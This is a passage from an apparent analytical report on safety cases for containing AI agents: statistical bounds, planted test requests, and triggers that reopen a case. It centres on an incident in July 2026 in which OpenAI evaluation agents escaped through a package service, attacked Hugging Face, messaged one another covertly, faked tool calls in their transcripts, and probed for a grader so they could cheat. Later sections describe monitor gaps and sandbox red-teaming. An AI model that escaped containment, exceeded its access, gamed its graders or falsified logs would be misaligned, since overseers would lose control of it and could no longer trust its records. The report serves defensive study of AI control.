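| 5,000,000 (1,000 days) | 11% | 90% |

The first few clean days nearly rule out "visible". After that, a long clean record fits "hidden" better than "low", because even a low rate would probably have produced a violation by then. Confidence falls much less if "never" is also possible. Salako and Zhao's theorem excludes a failure rate of exactly zero, but they report preliminary results in which allowing a rate of zero makes the doubts about independence matter much less.

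A proof about the gate gives reviewers a reason to take seriously the claim that it will never fail. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly argue that good engineering practice is evidence that software might be free of faults, but not evidence for any particular failure rate.

Even in the last column, "hidden" has risen from 5% to 10%, and more clean days won't bring it down. Reviewers have to measure *d*, for example by planting violations in the log and checking whether its readers notice them. If readers notice all of 20 planted violations, *d* is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence. The 40-day bound then becomes about 32 violations a year, with a combined confidence of at least 90%. This works only if the planted violations are as hard to spot as real ones. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method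 for evaluating deployed AI systems, credits human oversight only when somebody has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload.

### Refused requests

If the agent never made an out-of-scope request, 200,000 clean actions are poor evidence about the gate. Suppose that 400 out-of-scope requests also reached the gate in those 40 days, and the gate refused them all. Let *m* be the gate's miss rate, the probability that it allows an out-of-scope request. Setting (1 − *m*)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on *m* of about 0.75%.

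This applies only to requests like the 400. If most of them were the same payment to the same unlisted account, they count as little more than one trial, because a gate that follows fixed rules normally treats identical requests alike.

The bound on *m* doesn't improve the yearly figure. At the same pace, 3,650 out-of-scope requests would arrive each year, and 0.75% of those is again about 27. But the bound measures the gate separately from the model. If an attacker took over the agent and made it send 1,000 similar requests a day, *p* would no longer be relevant, but the bound on *m* would still limit expected violations to about 7.5 a day.

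To measure how often the gate refuses out-of-scope requests, reviewers have to compare logged requests with the policy, including requests the gate allowed, without relying on the gate's decisions. If they search the log only for refusals, every out-of-scope request they find is one the gate refused, and even a bad gate scores 100%. Requests that bypassed the gate are missing from the count with either method.

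### Planted requests

A tester can get a reliable denominator by planting out-of-scope requests. The tester lists the requests, sends them by the same route as the agent's, and directs them to accounts the company controls in case any succeed. Comparing the list with the log then shows how many the gate allowed and how many the log failed to record. According to Srivastava, bounding the failure rate at 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 trials without a failure. A 1% bound takes 299, and a 0.1% bound takes 2,995. Srivastava also requires evaluators to set the acceptable rate before the test, so they can't choose one to suit the result.

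Planted requests can test the gate in a day. If it refuses all 2,995 of them, *m* is at most 0.1%. With 3,650 out-of-scope requests a year, that allows about 4 violations instead of 27. Ordinary operation would take about ten months to produce a clean log that supports the same limit on *m*.

However, the planted requests have to resemble the real ones, and a tester may not think of what a capable model would try. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar problem in 2011. Computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate very large numbers of tests, so the main doubt had shifted from the quantity of testing to whether engineers could trust the test software and how it identified failures. Huang counts results from attack tests only towards claims about those kinds of attack, unless a separate argument justifies applying them more widely.

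Past violations can serve as test requests. Huang replayed the 30 forbidden line restorations against a gate that enforces the rule, and the gate refused all 30. On its own, that count supports only the claim that the gate misses fewer than 9.5% of such requests. Huang can claim that the rule holds in every run because the gate executes only calls that pass the check. This claim assumes that every relevant call goes through the gate and that the gate retains the contract record. The replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

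Srivastava suggests measuring how much a control contributes by running otherwise identical tests with it on and off. In an invented example, a failure leads to harm in 12 of 40 tests with the control off and 1 of 80 with it on. The raw rates differ by a factor of 24, but Srivastava divides the highest plausible rate with the control on by the lowest plausible rate with it off, which supports only a reduction to 41% of the original rate.

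### Combining proof, tests and operating records

Suppose the company offers three pieces of evidence: a proof that the gate enforces its policy, the 2,995 planted requests that the gate refused, and the 40 clean days. Each adds to the others, because the proof covers every request the gate could receive, the planted requests test the gate as installed, and the 40 days come from real work rather than a tester's idea of it.

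Even so, Littlewood and Strigini expected only modest gains from combining evidence. A proof may contain an error, and even a correct proof is about a description of the system, which may not match the real one. A wrong proof puts no limit on the failure rate. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, a record that would help reviewers decide how much to trust a proof.

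How much the combination adds depends on whether the different kinds of evidence could be wrong together. The safeguards at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant illustrate this. According to Salako and Zhao, the plant's software-based protection system had a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands, and its hardwired backup had a target of one in 10,000. Multiplying these gives one in 10 million, which Littlewood and Strigini report as the requirement for the plant's protection system. But multiplying is correct only if the two systems fail independently. Otherwise, the probability that both fail could be as high as one in 10,000. Srivastava assumes the worst case unless there is evidence of independence.

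In a containment argument, the different pieces of evidence often share a hidden assumption of mediation, which means that every effect passes through the gate. The proof relies on this assumption, the tester sends planted requests to the gate, and the log contains only what reached it. If reviewers think there is a 3% chance of a route around the gate, none of this evidence reduces that chance, and neither would another 10,000 planted requests. Littlewood and Strigini suggest separately estimating the probability that such an assumption is true. For a conservative estimate, they would treat the system as failing whenever the assumption is false, so the company should then be at most 97% confident in its top claim.

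A shared interpretation can have the same effect. Huang checked the phone company's 20 rules with two separately written programs, and they agreed on all 9,120 verdicts. Both programs used the same reading of the rules, so their agreement is evidence that the code is correct, but not that the reading is. Huang also trained a warning system on the benchmark's pass and fail labels. It raised an alarm in 161 of the 231 runs the benchmark marked as failures, but in none of the 30 runs with a forbidden restoration, most of which the benchmark had marked as passes. Huang counts sources that share labels as one source. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise warns against pooling evidence without considering common causes of failure.

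Huang keeps different kinds of evidence apart in a ledger that records which deployment each result concerns and the assumptions behind it. The restoration rule is unmet for the agent without a gate, but it is established for the gated agent under stated assumptions. There is no evidence on the other 19 rules for the gated agent because nobody has run it.

Another thousand planted requests would therefore probably help the company less than evidence that doesn't assume mediation, such as the bank's list of payments or a check of who holds the credentials.

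### Log events that reopen the safety case

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed safety cases that engineers manage throughout a system's life. One way to do this is to attach safety performance indicators to the claims. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and the claim counts as violated if the measurement crosses it. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tried this on a simulated driving function that detects traffic cones. They measured the share of cones that the detector misses. Confidence in the claim rises gradually while that share stays within the threshold and drops immediately when it doesn't.

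The threshold for a containment claim can be zero, since one escape contradicts the claim. The gradual rise in confidence needs more caution, because Herd and colleagues assume that successive measurement periods are independent, and because a monitor that missed every violation would raise confidence just as steadily as a good one.

For the invented deployment, the safety case could list these events in advance:

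| Event | What it calls into question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An outside record shows an effect by the agent that has no gate entry | Mediation | Withdraw the case, since the proof and the tests don't cover that route |
| The gate allowed a request that the policy forbids | Enforcement | Withdraw the case, find the fault, repair it and restart *N* |
| The agent changed the gate or the log | Protection | Withdraw the case and distrust later entries |
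| A permitted sequence of actions caused harm | Scope | Withdraw the case and revise the policy |
| The gate, policy, model or tool list has a new version | Continuity | Restart *N*, unless somebody shows that the change is irrelevant |
| A planted request is missing from the log | The value of *d* | Recalculate the bounds with a lower *d* |
| Refusals rise suddenly or are of a new kind | Unchanged conditions | Investigate, and plant requests of the new kind |
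| Part of the log is missing or an anchor is late | The record itself | Leave the affected actions out of *N* until somebody explains the gap |

Each event needs a link to the claim it affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) gives every monitor an identifier that connects its log entries to a particular part of the safety case. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) also recommends that safety arguments for agents track changed assumptions and events that invalidate evidence, partly because AI systems may change faster than people can update a safety case by hand.

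Restarting everything after each change would be impractical, so Srivastava proposes a register that lists the components each piece of evidence depends on. If the model is critical to a test result, a patch to the model calls for a review, a minor change calls for a new test, and a major change invalidates the result. If the model is only relevant to the result, a patch calls for no action, a minor change calls for a review, and a major change calls for a new test. When a result becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved, and the person who authorised the deployment has to review that decision. The register doesn't track how many small patches add up, so organisations have to set their own limit. Nobody has yet tested whether the register leads to better decisions.

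These events can trigger a review only if someone detects them, so Srivastava's register also sets a review date for evidence and, optionally, an expiry date. Both dates apply even if the log stays clean.

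## A containment failure: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three times in the previous six weeks, OpenAI staff had noticed agents misusing the internal service through which they later escaped. Under a trigger list like the one for the invented deployment, any one of these instances of misuse would have been reason to withdraw a safety case that relied on that environment.

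### What the containment was meant to guarantee

OpenAI was testing how good its models are at cyberattacks using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, so it depended on containment to keep the attacks inside the test. Each agent ran in its own container, a separate computing environment, and other controls restricted what it could reach over the network. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it intended these controls to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic and connections to prohibited destinations, and to let staff trace network activity to a model. It also intended the agents to have no contact with one another.

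The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies. The agents had no internet access of their own. Containment therefore depended on the service making no connections for them except to fetch packages. But the service had a previously unknown flaw that agents could exploit to reach other sites.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents were trying to do. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's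 tests contain 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to compute the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows they expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the strings.

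### From escape to disclosure

The times below are in UTC and come mostly from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team notices disallowed internet access and messages between agents. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that it can continue. |
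| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of the package service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach a public website through the rebuilt service. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns internal data to an agent for the first time. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
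| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly. |

The breach began a little over three days after the agents first reached the internet through the rebuilt service. OpenAI's alert came eight days after that, on 19 July, and concerned a different attack, in which agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Its public disclosure came 13 days after the escape. Hugging Face noticed within days of the first exposure, much sooner than OpenAI. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that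 it didn't monitor by default.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through the package service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, running code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloading four private code repositories. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

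### Which claims were false

OpenAI didn't present its test environment in terms of the five claims, but they help to locate the failure.

| Claim | What happened | Whether records could have given a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Agents reached the internet through the package service, which bypassed the outbound network controls. | Yes, from 26 May, when agents had already done so. |
| Enforcement | The network controls refused at least one direct attempt to reach the internet. | A correct refusal reveals nothing about another route. |
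| Protection | Agents gained administrator control of the package service and falsified parts of their own transcripts. | Yes, responders found the administrator control on 5 July. |
| Scope | Agents used permitted access to shared storage to exchange messages. | Yes, the storage contained such messages from 12 May. |
| Continuity | OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, so earlier evidence no longer applied automatically. | A version record would show the change, but not whether the new version was safe. |

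The agents got out because the assumption of mediation was false. On the night of 9 July, an agent tried to reach the internet directly, and the network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package service. A reviewer who read only the network controls' log would have found a correct refusal and no violation. If reviewers count the package service as part of the gate, the same event is a failure of enforcement, because the gate made connections that the policy forbade. Either way, the safety case would have needed evidence that the service couldn't connect to anything else, and nobody could have had that evidence, because the service could make other connections.

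Before anyone exploited the July flaw, the records already contradicted the claim that agents couldn't use this service to reach the internet. Agents had reached it on 26 May through one flaw, and on 26 June they used another to become administrators of the service. OpenAI blocked the paths it knew about and restarted the evaluations two days after discovering the second compromise. No log could have revealed the July flaw in advance, but OpenAI could have concluded that a service in which agents had found two serious flaws within about a month probably had more.

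After the rebuild, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed, but another succeeded about 35 hours later. This illustrates Anderson's point that a failed attack leaves the state of the system unknown.

The messages between agents show how easily a scope claim can fail. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credentials for the package service, so they could leave notes for one another there without exploiting a flaw. Each action was a permitted use of storage. A rule like Muruaga's, which forbids combinations of actions within one session, would probably have missed this because the combination was spread over hundreds of sessions. Reviewers would have had to consider what many agents could do together with the access each one had.

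An internal team had seen the messages in May, and responders saw them again on 27 June. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the agents had a message board, or how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### What carries over to products

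The agents in the incident ran without the filters, instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products for customers. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but they are a good reason not to use the July figures to estimate how often agents in a product will attempt something similar.

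A hundredfold reduction still falls short of containment. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, seven of the 700 would have remained, and the attack didn't need many agents to begin, since Wijk and colleagues found that a single agent discovered both the working Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract internal data.

The same kind of failure could occur in a product with a service that the agent can't control but can send requests to, if that service can reach places the agent can't. The invoice assistant, for example, might use a service that downloads invoices from suppliers' websites. If the assistant could make that service send data elsewhere, effect exclusivity would be false, and a proof about the payment gate would not cover the leak. Reviewers should include every such service in the trusted base.

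### What the records established afterwards

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security signals with detecting the attack. Investigators then used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, and reconstructed the attack in hours. Commercial models had refused to process the attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines. A later reconstruction counted about 17,600 actions. According to Schneier on Security, it drew on the agents' own logs, which the agents had left on an outside machine.

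Like the delivery log in the March example, these records showed what had happened but not who was responsible. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked that out by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package service. Either company could have been mistaken about its own records, but all these matches would be very hard to explain by chance.

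Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had two main sources:

- About 1.2 million entries from the shared storage, which agents had written to communicate with one another.
- About 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI's systems had recorded.

OpenAI supplied both. The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the research model. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Like the comparison in the Hearsay study, this check can't detect an action missing from both sources. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators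 had to reconstruct those times.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had faked, so they did not match what had run. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but a successful fake might leave no trace. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries because they were false when first recorded, as were aider's false records in the Hearsay study.

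OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two reports may be about different logs, but Wijk and colleagues describe specific altered outputs in the transcripts they received, and believe a grader would have used these same transcripts. A safety case that cites transcripts from this environment should therefore explain which log they come from and whether an agent could have influenced it.

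The shared storage has a different weakness, which is that OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and after agents had regained administrator powers. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in a way that matters, but can't rule it out. An anchor from 13 July would have let them check for changes made after that date.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT‑5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. It made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

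The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running around 01:30 on 12 July. They also didn't establish which cheating methods agents used when they finally submitted their answers.

More importantly for a containment argument, OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover how effective the safeguards were or how far the breach extended. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. The independent report is therefore strong evidence about how the agents behaved, but the explanation of why the barriers failed comes mainly from OpenAI.

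### The October replay

In October, OpenAI ran the recorded activity from July through its newer monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its responders time to stop the activity, according to The Tribune. In July, the alert came more than eight days after the breach began.

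The comparison depends on which event counts as the escape. Agents first reached a public website 76 hours before the breach. On 9 July, 44 hours before the breach, they started running code in an outside company's customer environment. If "more than 30 hours" means only slightly more, the alert would have come after both events. It could still have protected Hugging Face, but too late to keep the agents out of the customer environment.

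A replay is a sensible test because a monitor that missed the July activity would clearly be inadequate, but passing is much weaker evidence that the monitor is adequate. OpenAI had studied the incident in detail by then and could have designed or adjusted the monitor with it in mind. Dai and colleagues addressed this problem in the Hearsay study by fixing their rules before they collected new runs. The replay also covers only one incident. By the method used for planted violations, one detection in one trial establishes with 95% confidence only that the monitor detects at least 5% of such incidents. The hundreds of agents don't count as separate trials because they shared tools and copied one another.

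The agents in a recording can't respond to the monitor either. A future model might detect the monitor and act differently, or find a route that produces none of the signals from July. A replay also doesn't show how often the monitor flags harmless activity. Responders who receive many false alarms may be slow to act on a real one.

An alert only helps if someone stops the agents. The responders on 27 June received an alert, correctly identified its source and let the evaluation continue. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. The replay tests the monitor but not these decisions.

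METR thinks independent researchers should examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address an incident's root causes. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. To evaluate the monitor, outsiders could design new escapes, keep them secret from OpenAI until the test, and count detections and false alarms.

### Two other escapes

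A second escape, in September, tested the monitoring more fairly because nobody had chosen it in advance. During training, a model used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards.

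This is better evidence for the monitor than the replay, since it includes a real alert and a real response. It is still a single success, and an undetected escape would never be counted. The mediation claim had also failed again. Eighteen minutes is fast for a human response, but an agent can do a lot in that time. In July, agents shared live Hugging Face credentials with one another 26 minutes after the first server exposed its data.

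The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July, which occurred during misconfigured evaluations, involved a simpler failure. No barrier separated the models from outside systems, although the evaluators had assumed that one did. They lacked a check that the barrier existed in the environment the models were using. Proof that such a barrier works correctly, or evidence that models had failed to get past it elsewhere, would have been irrelevant.

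Testers can often get that evidence with little effort by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run. If the attempt succeeds, the barrier is missing or misconfigured. This test would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because simple attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, less than two days before the agents found a way through.

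## A developer's safety cases: OpenAI's practice since September 2026

Eight days after the September escape, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

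By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced. To judge what this adds to a containment argument, a reader has to distinguish between what OpenAI recommends, what it says is in force, and what outsiders have checked.

### The September guidelines

The technical guidelines have three main parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, gives the details.

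Alignment training is meant to stop reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Developers should clean their training tasks using AI agents and manual review, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the environment. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds beyond which work can't proceed. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might then learn to leave out the incriminating thoughts that monitors rely on reading.

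To test containment, OpenAI recommends that developers first do a safety analysis, then use checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) to attack the sandbox and the systems around it. It also recommends attacking every service the model could access, such as an internet cache. The July agents got out through a service of that kind. Separately, OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agent transcripts.

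Monitoring should have high recall, meaning it catches nearly all misaligned actions. A serious alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so an agent that OpenAI's staff or customers use needs a separate argument.

### What OpenAI says is in force

Some of the measures predate the guidelines. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had begun to require stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It had also designed its network controls so that one compromised component wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. Many jobs involving Astra were still on hold until they met the new standard.

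OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a restructured research system and three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The table combines these accounts with the September guidelines and matches each measure to the claim it mainly concerns.

| Measure | Status, according to OpenAI | Claim |
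|---|---|---|
| Frontier training without live internet access | In force | Mediation |
| Sandboxes, virtual machines and network perimeters | In force | Mediation and protection |
| Removal of vulnerable shared services | In force since August | Mediation and scope |
| Attacks on the sandbox by OpenAI's own models | Recommended in September, in use by October | Mediation and protection |
| Write-once storage for transcripts | Recommended | Protection of the log |
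| Refusal of model output to unauthorised jobs | In force | Enforcement |
| An approved safety case for each research job that runs agents | In force | Continuity |
| Monitoring of agents that use tools | In force for all internal deployments | None directly, but it can reveal that a claim is false |
| Training against reward hacking | Partly in force since August | None, but it may make escape attempts rarer |

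OpenAI's posts describe its safeguards, but no post is a full safety case for a particular training run. OpenAI has agreed to show one outside assessor "safety case documentation" and unreleased models. This suggests the approved cases are internal documents. If so, outsiders can see which measures OpenAI has chosen but not the argument that they are sufficient.

In November, OpenAI wrote that the July incident showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". It relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access.

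How much the extra layers add depends on whether they could fail together, as it does for the two protection systems at Sizewell B. In July, agents also read credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so an agent that gets out of the sandbox may be well placed to attack the monitor too.

### Control Room

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that tracks research jobs and can stop them. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

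1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor decides that the job should stop, it sends the ID to Control Room, which refuses all further requests from that job.

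The model's output stops within 35 seconds of the instruction. The delay comes from a cache that OpenAI needs to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room is down, no job gets any output, much as Muruaga's gate blocks every action when it can't reach its evidence store.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is decentralised and changes often, while the engine has only a few uniform paths to protect. For similar reasons, Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be small and impossible to skip. But Control Room gates only the model's output. It decides whether a job may continue, not whether a particular file change or network request is within scope. A command the agent has already started might also keep running after the output stops, as one did in the tests in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*.

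The 35 seconds also begin only after a person or an automated system has decided to intervene. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaced a concern. For a highest-priority alert, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was false before they were expected to pause the job. Even if OpenAI met both targets, an agent could have up to about an hour before the pause. The automatic pause that OpenAI recommended in September would remove much of that time.

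According to Raj, every research job that runs agents must be linked to an approved safety case. This could help support the continuity claim if something also checks that the job still matches the case. Otherwise a researcher could add a tool to an approved job and run it under a safety case that doesn't cover the tool. The requirement came only six weeks after OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, so some of the approved documents probably fall short of its own ideal.

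### Testing the sandbox with OpenAI's own models

OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries, and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

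Red-teaming is most useful when it produces findings like these. Each one contradicted a claim about the system as it then stood, and OpenAI could act on it before an uncontrolled model found the same weakness. It is harder to say what a later round without findings would establish. Anderson's objection still applies, although a reviewer could learn something from how much effort each round took and how the number of findings changed between rounds.

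Using the models themselves as attackers partly answers the worry of Clymer and colleagues that a human red team may be less capable than the system it stands in for. However, a checkpoint from halfway through a run may be weaker than the finished model, so developers have to repeat the test as training proceeds. The model also has to try its best and report what it finds. A model that wanted to escape later would have a reason to hide the best route it found, and its results would look the same as those of a model that found nothing.

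### Write-once storage for transcripts

Write-once storage lets users add data but not change or delete it. If somebody tried to change the €900 request in the invoice assistant's log to €90, a hash chain would reveal the change, but the original figure might be lost. Write-once storage would block the change and keep the €900. OpenAI's recommendation is meant partly to prevent accidental edits and make investigations reliable, and keeping the original serves those purposes better than detecting its loss.

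The storage rule gives less protection against a forger who controls the storage, because they could copy the log to a new account, change the figure in the copy, and present it as the original. The new account would then protect the forgery from further changes. An anchored hash chain would expose the substitution, so it is worth using both.

Neither helps if a transcript is already false when it reaches storage, as some were in July, when agents faked tool calls. So it matters whether the agent can influence the software that writes the transcript, and when that software sends each entry. If the software waits until the end of a run, the agent has the whole run to alter the record.

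Some storage services also let an administrator override the write-once rule or shorten how long it applies. Agents gained administrator control of a different service in July, so a safety case would need evidence that no credential an agent can access gives control over the transcripts. The case would be stronger if the people who run the training couldn't override the rule either.

OpenAI would still decide which outsiders could read the transcripts. The July investigators had to rely on what OpenAI supplied, and write-once storage wouldn't have let them search for transcripts they hadn't received. An outside party with a running list of digests could at least tell whether a set included every transcript that had been stored. A rule about transcripts also might not cover the shared storage where the July agents left messages.

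### The METR and Redwood review

On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood began a three-week pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

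They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a way Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, might bypass its restrictions and use all the permissions of the person running it. In October, METR and Redwood disclosed that agents could in principle bypass or disable OpenAI's monitoring. A safety case that relies on a monitor therefore has to include the monitor in the protection claim.

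CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports the review's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from the stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If violations were spread evenly over the traffic and the monitor caught every one in the eligible part, the detection probability *d* from the earlier calculation would be between 0.75 and 0.94. The invented deployment's bound of 27 violations a year would then rise to between 29 and 36. An agent that knew which traffic was exempt could commit many more violations undetected.

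These figures describe the system on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it during the review, and in November OpenAI said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI also says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. The review is good evidence that the protection claim was false in July, but the only evidence so far about the repaired system is OpenAI's statement. Retesting the known flaws would presumably take less work than finding them did, though it couldn't rule out new ones.

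The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. METR had better terms earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The July summary has no such statement, so its readers can't tell how much the redactions matter.

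### The four November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get internal resources such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The terms below come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as thezvi quotes them.

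| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
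| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

None of the four assessments focuses mainly on the sandbox or the network barriers. They may show how likely a model is to attempt an escape and whether anyone would notice, but for now the evidence that no route out exists comes mostly from OpenAI. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader test of the monitors but have not yet settled its scope.

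One of the claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To support it, Apollo would need records that would have captured any attempt, and the July coverage estimate suggests that such records don't exist for the whole period. Apollo may well have to report that it cannot determine whether part of the claim is true.

Apollo's publication terms are better than those from the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that.

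On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short because they are brief, limit whom the assessors can talk to, and exclude OpenAI's internal Slack messages. None of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That gap matters because on 27 June responders received an alert and let the evaluation continue, and an assessor who studied only the monitor would have counted that alert as a success.

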